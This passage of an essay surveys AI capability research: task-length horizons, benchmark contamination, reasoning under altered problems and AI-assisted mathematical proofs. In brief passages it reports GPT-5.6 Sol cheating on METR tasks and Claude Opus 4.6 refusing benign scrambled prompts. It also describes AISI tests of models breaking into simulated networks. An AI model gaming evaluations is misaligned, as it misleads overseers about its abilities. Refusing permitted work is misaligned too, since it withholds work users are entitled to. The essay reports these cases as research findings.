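The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, which were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may direct a model towards success instead of likely continuations. These models also worked out each turn without referring back to their old answers. Deleting the history helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their own answers only partly fixed the problem.

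Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without written reasoning, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, could reliably add more than six words at once. The largest number of words that reasoning models could add correctly at least 80 per cent of the time was over 100 for DeepSeek-R1 (the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3), 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If errors were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about one in 540 steps and GPT-5 about one in 10,000. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step therefore corresponds to an 18-fold difference in task length.

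These results overturn part of *Faith and Fate*. Models that can write out their reasoning now follow far longer chains of calculation, so its experiments don't show a fixed limit. The older finding holds up better when models answer without written steps. According to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which used 43 benchmarks, models such as GPT-5.5 working this way have an even chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. That length has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

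Adding numbers from a list differs greatly from real work, where an agent has many possible actions, often several good plans, and the chance to undo a mistake. But Sinha and colleagues also found that earlier errors led to later ones in three more realistic tests, which involved household tasks in a text-based world, online shopping and questions that require research. They consider good performance on their addition task necessary but not sufficient for long work.

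### Repairs and hard steps

The formula p^H treats every error as fatal. In programming, many aren't, because a failed test shows that something is wrong and the model can try again. If a model repairs a share r of its errors, only the rest can end the task, and the horizon becomes:

H ≈ 0.69/[(1 − p) × (1 − r)]

A model that is 99 per cent accurate at each step and repairs nine in ten of its errors can get as far through a long task as one that is 99.9 per cent accurate and repairs none. Learning to notice and repair errors can therefore help as much as making a tenth as many. Glitchwire, summarising a 2025 paper by METR, reports that newer models were much less likely to repeat failed actions and more likely to change their approach after an error.

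The formula also treats all steps as equally hard. Suppose a task has 99 easy steps, each of which a model gets right 99.99 per cent of the time, and one hard step, which it gets right half the time. The model will complete the task 49.5 per cent of the time. Perfecting the easy steps would raise this only to 50 per cent, so most of the gain has to come from the hard step.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks of similar length differ greatly in how difficult they are for the model. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of these tasks and failed on every attempt at another third. METR normally makes six attempts per task. If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, all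 six would have the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks, rather than two-thirds.

So GPT-5 failed mostly because it could not do certain tasks, not because it made random errors in tasks it could do. This seems to fit the coverage argument, which predicts that failures cluster at unfamiliar steps, better than it fits evenly spread unreliability. But a task can also be hard because it is intricate or badly suited to the model's tools, and METR's figures don't separate these causes from unfamiliarity.

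### METR's time horizons

It is rarely possible to count the steps in real work, so METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs. Contractors with about five years' relevant experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

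chance of success = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because the parts of a long task must fit together.

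GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Late that year, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but wrote in March that this already looked much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

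The interval is so wide because METR was running out of long tasks. In its January update, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks in June. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

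In a March analysis of its own choices, METR (2026) found that the selection of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Reasonable alternatives to the fitted curve lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to a factor of two. Leaving out the tasks publicly available online cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. The fall came almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thought the scores were probably legitimate, not a result of contamination, and that the drop showed how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

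The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the calculation. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

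However, a tenfold increase in the human time a task takes can be a larger advance at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take any smooth shape. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time across this range hides that uneven progress.

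In November 2026, METR published new results that added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where success was harder to define. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

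### Long work outside METR's tests

One of the clearest recent jumps is in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start.

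A small gain in accuracy per step could produce this leap from never succeeding to always succeeding on a long task. In a job of 200 steps, raising accuracy per step from 98 to 99.9 per cent raises the chance of success from 2 to 82 per cent. The success rates also fit another explanation, that the newer models became able to do one crucial thing that GPT-5.6 Sol could not, such as finding a weakness that nobody had planted.

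Progress looks slower in companies' everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how its staff use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

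Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from these data and similar figures from Google that METR's chart gives a misleading picture of real work. Using models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Naam estimated that METR's method would give the best model in September a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

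Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation well beyond what METR considers reliable, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. An 80 per cent horizon also falls sharply when even a modest share of a company's tasks are beyond its agents, however long they can work on the rest. But METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work and has found that agents do worse on messy tasks, so long horizons on well-specified software tasks probably don't carry over in full to the work of software developers.

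### What training data contributes

The argument from experience starts from the shortage of trial and error in text, which is greatest for long tasks. Public code archives, for example, seldom include the failed tests and abandoned plans from several days of work. Developers could pay people to record them, but Sinha and colleagues note that human supervision of very long tasks is too expensive to scale. With reinforcement learning, developers need only a way to score the outcome, and the model produces its own record of the work.

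The timing suggests that later training and reasoning have driven much of the recent growth in horizons. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while horizons across the leading models kept doubling. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The contrast between software and judgement also supports this explanation, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer.

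A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If errors per step fell as fast as the data term in the refitted scaling law, the 2.7-fold yearly growth of training sets would lengthen horizons by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The trend of doubling every 210 days is a factor of 3.3 a year. To explain that trend, the direct effect of more text would have to be much stronger than its effect on loss. The calculation doesn't rule this out, because errors on real tasks need not follow the data term. It also leaves out an indirect effect, since more text lets developers make good use of larger models.

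DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a more direct comparison because they share the same pretraining. More pretraining data therefore can't explain why R1 could add so many more numbers in one turn. But V3 also improved considerably when asked to reason in writing, so reinforcement learning can't explain the whole difference either.

Pretraining still matters. METR's trend began with GPT-2 in 2019, long before companies used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Greenblatt also observed that the large increases in reinforcement learning by mid-2025 had brought faster progress but not a very large jump. Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to learn from. A model with 99 per cent accuracy per step and no ability to repair errors would complete a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, so a developer could spend heavily on training that almost never produced a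 reward. At 99.9 per cent, the model would succeed more than a third of the time. A modest improvement from pretraining can therefore make a long task learnable.

This makes it difficult to separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the formula with repairs, the two effects multiply. If pretraining halves the errors per step and reinforcement learning teaches a model to repair nine in ten of those that remain, the horizon grows twentyfold, compared with twofold from pretraining alone and tenfold from reinforcement learning alone.

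None of these measurements isolates the effect of data. METR compares finished products that differ in size, pretraining text, later training and software. Sinha and colleagues varied model size, but the larger Gemma models also trained on more text. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to pretrain models of the same size on different amounts of text, give them all the same reinforcement learning, and record how often each model makes errors and how often it recovers from them. If more text mainly reduced errors on familiar steps, horizons would lengthen on tasks made of such steps but stay short on tasks with even one new step. If more text also improved recovery from unexpected failures, horizons would lengthen on both kinds of task.

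## Whether models solve problems unlike those they were trained on

A long task can consist entirely of familiar steps, so completing one doesn't show that a model can solve new kinds of problem. To test that ability, researchers have to separate recall from transfer (applying what a model has learned to problems that weren't in its training data). They have altered test questions, traced answers back to the training text, and set problems that nobody had solved.

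### Contaminated tests

Once test questions are public, a model can score highly either by remembering the answers or by applying skills it learned on other problems. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, a model has to fix 500 real bugs from public Python projects, and automatic tests check each fix. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the automatic tests OpenAI audited rejected correct fixes.

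These two defects make each other worse. Suppose an automatic test requires a function name that the task description never mentions. A model that fixes the bug but chooses another name will fail, while one that remembers the published fix will pass. Once scores are high, further gains may therefore come mostly from remembering more fixes, even if earlier gains came from better programming.

### Fresh questions

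The simplest remedy is to write new questions of the same kind. GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, and by mid-2024 the best models answered over 95 per cent of its test questions correctly. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 similar problems written by people.

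The new problems were designed to be as hard as the old ones. When people tried to pick out the one new problem in a set of five, they were right 21.8 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. A model that did worse on the new problems had therefore probably benefited from having the old ones in its training data.

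The worst-affected models scored about 8 per cent lower on GSM1k, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that gave the original questions a higher probability tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised those questions. But even these models could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 per cent lower but still answered over half of GSM1k correctly, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

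The leading companies may have removed test questions from their training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues think better reasoning is a more likely explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of overfitting, and it would be odd for Mistral to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

In terms of the coverage formula, GSM1k measures accuracy on questions absent from the training data, and each model kept most of its score. Defenders of the coverage argument can reply that stored templates were enough, because the new questions required no new methods.

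### Altered questions

Researchers can test whether a model generalises by changing a known question in ways that should not make it harder. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Some versions also included an irrelevant detail. For example, a question about how many apples a family picked might mention that five were small, and a model might wrongly subtract them. Adding one such detail cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

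*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) found that most models it tested scored about 95 per cent on the original GSM8K questions, but nearly all lost around 10 per cent when the numbers changed and the steps stayed the same. Deeper changes to the problems lowered scores more. The drop after changing only the numbers looks like evidence of memorisation, but Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that a model may have chosen the right method and made an arithmetic mistake.

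Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, avoided this problem by returning to the same 100 questions and keeping their numbers. The study tested four models on 4,473 altered versions. The scores below give more weight to versions that differ more from the original:

| Change to the question | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
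|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Different wording | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Longer background | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

Adding irrelevant sentences barely affected the two strongest models, although this kind of change had greatly reduced performance in 2024. The problems kept their original numbers, however, so these results can't show whether the models would also handle new numbers.

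All four models had trouble with questions that had an impossible premise, such as a day with 30 hours. The three models from OpenAI and Google flagged the problem only 7 to 8 per cent of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. All four did much better with missing information, which they identified in at least 92 per cent of cases. The prompt asked for a number, so the models may have treated impossible premises as hypothetical. Even so, a model can apply a procedure correctly without checking whether it makes sense to use it.

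Golikov and colleagues tested newer models on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. They disguised the text in 13 ways, for example by reversing the words or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid, and usually told the models how to decode it. On average, GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 per cent. The scores of two smaller open-weight models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, fell by 53 and 47 per cent, although answers longer than 32,000 tokens were counted as failures. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52 per cent, mainly because it refused many of the scrambled prompts. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attacks.

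These results show that the best models can handle problems presented in very unfamiliar ways. They are weaker evidence on whether the models relied on recall, because the underlying problems were public, and a model that had decoded one could still have recalled the answer from training.

Frontier models can still lose accuracy when olympiad-style problems are altered in more targeted ways, as examples in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) show. Some of the changes exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions that an expert would recognise. The examples don't show how often these weaknesses would appear in ordinary use.

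### Changed rules

A harder test changes the rules so that the familiar answer is wrong. In base 9, for instance, digits run from 0 to 8, and 25 + 37 makes 63, not 62. A model with a general understanding of addition should be able to adjust, while one that has mainly memorised base-10 sums should struggle.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks with changed rules. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models understood the changes. The models usually did better than chance but substantially worse than under the normal rules, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The gap remained in many cases where GPT-4 had clearly understood the change. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) summarises the finding as evidence that models have some abstract ability but also rely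 heavily on narrow procedures that do not transfer easily.

Small reasoning models showed a similar gap two years later. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8 per cent on ordinary problems and 41.2 per cent on problems with rules that contradicted what it had learned. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2 and 36.0 per cent.

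*MatheMagic* (2025) gave models examples of an altered arithmetic and counted how often they wrongly gave the answer that would be right in ordinary arithmetic. Larger models such as Qwen2.5 32B adapted as they saw more examples, but still used ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would explain, and weaker models did so more often still. Here memorised knowledge interferes with generalisation, much as memorised false labels overrode what the image classifier had learned.

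A lower score doesn't prove that a general method is missing, though. Most people who understand base 9 would also add more slowly and make more mistakes in it than in base 10, which they have practised all their lives. The size of the gap and whether it shrinks in stronger models are more informative than its existence. The later experiments used fairly small models, so they provide little evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

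### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Apple researchers started a much more public argument with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step, rather than altering published questions. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers compared pairs of models with and without long written reasoning, including DeepSeek's R1 and V3.

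On easy puzzles, models without long reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models. Reasoning models pulled ahead at medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, which the researchers took as evidence of a fundamental limit.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributed the models' failures to the design of the test. Solving Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At ten tokens a move, the answer would exceed 300,000 tokens, more than the models could write. The comment also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve them. It proposed asking for a program that generates the moves, which would test whether a model knows the method without making it write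 out every step.

The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable is decisive for those puzzles. The objection about length explains less, because the models were already failing at around ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens. Accumulated small mistakes are a better explanation for those failures, since even a model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right has only a 36 per cent chance of completing all 1,023. But GPT-5 has since added more than 2,000 numbers in one turn, which takes about as many steps as an 11-disk puzzle.

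Asking for a program also has a weakness, because Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could recall the solution from a textbook. The most interesting result for the debate about memorisation was that one model could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but no more than about five in a solvable version of River Crossing. The Apple researchers suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. That fits the coverage argument, but River Crossing also requires more searching, whereas a short rule gives every move in Tower of Hanoi. A fair comparison would need equally difficult puzzles that differ only in how often people write about them.

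### Tracing answers to training text

Researchers with access to a model's training data can look for the documents that influenced an answer instead of guessing what the model has seen. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of five million documents from their pretraining text.

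They estimated how much each document had contributed to an answer with an influence function, which in simplified form is:

influence of document d on answer q ≈ g_q · H⁻¹g_d

Here g_d is the gradient for the document and g_q is the gradient for the answer. H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the loss, because the same size of change in the parameters changes the loss more in some directions than in others. If the result is large and positive, learning from the document should have made the answer more probable.

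For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents seldom contained the answer, but the same ones tended to influence many problems of one type because they demonstrated the method. A page or piece of code that explains how to calculate the slope of a line could help with any slope problem, whatever its numbers.

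This is good evidence that the models were not looking up stored answers to these problems, which would be the simplest form of memorisation. But influence functions are approximations, and the sample was a small part of the training text, so it may have missed an influential document that contained the answer. The mathematics was also elementary. The finding is equally consistent with Chollet's account of stored templates and the compression argument, since both predict that models will reuse methods.

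Xinyi Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, also from 2024. They counted how often related phrases from a question and its answer, such as "capital of Portugal" and "Lisbon", appeared together in the training text. Then they checked how closely the models' probabilities followed these counts. The relation was strongest for factual questions and weaker for translation and mathematical reasoning, where the models produced more text unlike their training data.

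More recent work complicates the distinction between facts and reasoning. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) examined each token of models' written reasoning for signs that common patterns in the training data had influenced it. Applied mathematics and formula calculations had higher memorisation scores than simpler tasks such as counting and capitalising words. A model can use a general method and still fill in some of the steps from memory. Fixed phrases can be harmless, since mathematicians also write "let x be" without thinking about it, but they are a fault when the usual next step is wrong for the problem.

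### Problems with no known answer

If an answer did not exist when a model was trained, there is no need to search the training data for it. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, comes close to meeting this condition, because mathematicians wrote the problems for the test and did not publish most of them. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. QbitAI reported in September 2026, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. However, someone already knew the answers, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to many of the problems.

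Unsolved problems are a stronger test, provided they really are unsolved. A problem can stay on a list of open questions because nobody has noticed the paper that answers it. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026), OpenAI announced solutions in October 2025 to ten obscure problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it soon emerged that the model had found solutions already in the literature.

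This explanation can't account for the results of 2026, which Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May, an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of further results.

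On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes below any large number stays very close to a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) separately confirmed that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

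Google DeepMind followed on 2 December with a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but in larger number systems this can fail. If the square root of −5 is allowed, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). An object called the class group measures how far unique factorisation fails. In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistical patterns in the class groups of number systems called imaginary quadratic fields. For each odd prime p, they predicted that these groups have on average exactly 2 elements that give the identity element, which acts like 1 in multiplication, when p copies are combined.

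According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), mathematicians had proved this only for p = 3, in 1971. For p = 5 they had not even shown that the average was finite. That requires the total over fields up to size X to grow no faster than X, but the best bound, from 2000, allowed it to grow slightly faster than X^(5/4). Ignoring constants, that would allow an average of about 1,000 at X = 10^12. The new proof shows that the average approaches 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, made the original discovery and later developed it.

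No model could have recalled these proofs, because nobody had published them. The only rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, appeared publicly a few hours after Alpöge's.

### New proofs from known methods

A new proof can still build on old ideas. Alpöge describes the Riemann argument as descended from a method Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, in which polynomials over a finite number system replace whole numbers. The method is to construct a function with a repeated zero at every point one wants to count. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, so this limits the number of points.

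Detecting repeated zeros requires something like differentiation, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. By Alpöge's account, a simpler case suggested looking for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude then proposed a very long chain of these lifts, whose length grows as the square root of the numbers under study. Alpöge had steered the work towards this setting, but writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

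The proof therefore recombines known methods. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This is still a demanding form of transfer, because specialists had the same published methods and did not find the combination. Williams notes that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. If stored templates can produce this result, the templates and the means of combining them must be very general.

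In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof amazing but doubts that the achievement will carry over to other fields. An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and it relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics built over years. Medicine and business have nothing similar, and answers there are much harder to check. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else.

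The point about other fields is strong, and the proofs alone can't refute it. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas general-purpose language models produced these proofs. The length of the Riemann proof is also weak evidence of brute force, because five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote it in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length.

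Human guidance also mattered less in some other cases. Torres reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* found the collection uneven shortly after its release. OpenAI had published 722 papers supporting 377 proofs and said it had formally verified about 42 per cent of the papers. It had already withdrawn three because of a misplaced minus sign, and some experts found others too vague to assess. But Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, said the release clearly included major advances.

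Successes on open problems can also mislead because if a company tries thousands of problems and announces those it solves, the list will favour problems that suit its models. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reply that this was a reasonable doubt about earlier results, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Solving one famous problem can't establish how often models succeed on research problems in general, but it makes selection a much less likely explanation for their best results.

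### What the systems had besides data

Developers trained all these systems by reinforcement learning as well as on text, and the systems used a great deal of computation while they worked. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on their September result. Long searches are especially useful in mathematics, where a proof checker can identify the rare attempt that works.

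The evidence for transfer is therefore strongest where training text, practice and checking are combined. Leading models solve new problems of familiar types, cope with unfamiliar wording, and combine published methods into proofs that no one had found. Evidence that models can drop a familiar rule when a problem needs a different one is weaker and comes mostly from older or smaller models. Training text probably supplied most of the mathematical knowledge behind the new proofs, since a model can't combine methods it has never encountered. But the proofs don't show how much of the ability to combine methods came from pretraining and how much from later practice and long searches.

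## Whether data and parameters alone can make a model adaptable

The mathematical proofs of 2026 came from systems that already knew a great deal of mathematics, so they say little about how quickly a model can pick up something unfamiliar. The best-known argument that scale cannot supply this ability starts, like the coverage argument, from François Chollet's definition of intelligence:

1. A system's intelligence is the efficiency with which it turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.
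2. With unlimited data, developers can make a system skilled at any task without making it better at learning.
3. A high level of skill is therefore weak evidence of adaptability.
4. More data and parameters buy only skill, so they cannot by themselves make a model generally adaptable.

The first three steps are the core of Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The last step does not follow from them, because showing that data can produce skill without adaptability does not show that data never produce adaptability.

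### Efficiency as the measure

In simplified form, Chollet scores a system on each task as follows, then averages over a range of tasks:

intelligence on a task ≈ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty is high when the test situations differ greatly from those in training. Suppose two systems with the same prior knowledge learn to play a new card game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. Chollet defines the quantities in this measure through the lengths of computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly, so researchers need practical tests instead.

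Chollet does not present this as the only valid definition, and the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. The disagreement matters little here, because adaptability means learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently, whether or not that is all of intelligence.

"Generally adaptable" also needs a limit, since people are not adaptable to everything. They struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, and they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route through a set of points. Chollet therefore uses the range of tasks that people can learn as the standard.

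A harder problem is deciding when to start counting experience. If the count starts with pretraining, a language model has trillions of tokens of experience and looks extremely inefficient. If it starts when the model is first given a new task, pretraining is prior knowledge, which matters only to the extent that it already contains parts of the solution. The later start is more useful to someone who wants to know how quickly a model will learn their task. Employers likewise don't include years of schooling in the time a new employee takes to learn the job.

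### How data can buy skill

Chollet's simplest example is a program with a table that lists situations and the right action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and takes the action listed there. With enough entries, it could play any video game well, but adding entries would never make it better at learning.

However, the number of entries needed grows very quickly with the number of variables. If six variables describe a situation and each has ten possible values, a million entries cover every case. With 20 such variables, it takes 10^20 entries, over 300,000 times the estimated number of tokens in the usable stock of public text. Developers can produce skill this way in a narrow game, but not in open-ended conversation or programming, where a model has to generalise further than the table does to do well.

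Training on 45,000 years of play made OpenAI Five, a system that played the strategy game Dota 2, good enough to beat top players. That is about 40,000 times as much play as a person gets from 10,000 hours of practice. Chollet notes that when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

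Such cases imply a limit on scaling only if more data never help a network generalise further. Chollet thought this was true of the networks of 2019, which he compared to the table, but he accepted that later methods might generalise more strongly.

An experiment by Allan Raventós, Mansheej Paul and colleagues (2023) shows that the assumption can fail. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on prompts containing pairs of numbers linked by a hidden rule. The network had to work out the rule from the pairs and predict the next answer. When the training data contained few different rules, the network acted as if it were choosing among rules it had already seen and did badly on new ones. Once the number of rules passed a threshold, it handled new ones almost as well as the standard statistical method.

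This is in-context learning, and the network acquired it from data. It did so because the training tasks were varied, which suggests that a larger corpus helps adaptability most when it adds new kinds of problem. However, every rule in the experiment belonged to one mathematical family. A large language model might learn thousands of such families and still fail at a task outside all of them.

The result also poses a problem for Chollet's 2019 framework, which treats the training algorithm as the intelligent system and the frozen network as its product, a "skill program" for a particular task. That description fits OpenAI Five, but it fits a language model less well because the frozen network can itself learn tasks that its developers did not choose.

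### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet wanted a test whose tasks would be new to both systems and their developers, because developers who know the tasks can build in the answers or generate unlimited practice examples. In the first two ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which some psychologists attribute to infants.

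ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses games instead. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the system receives a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score comes close to measuring learning efficiency directly, because it compares the number of actions the system takes to complete each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

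Scores on both tests have risen very quickly:

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
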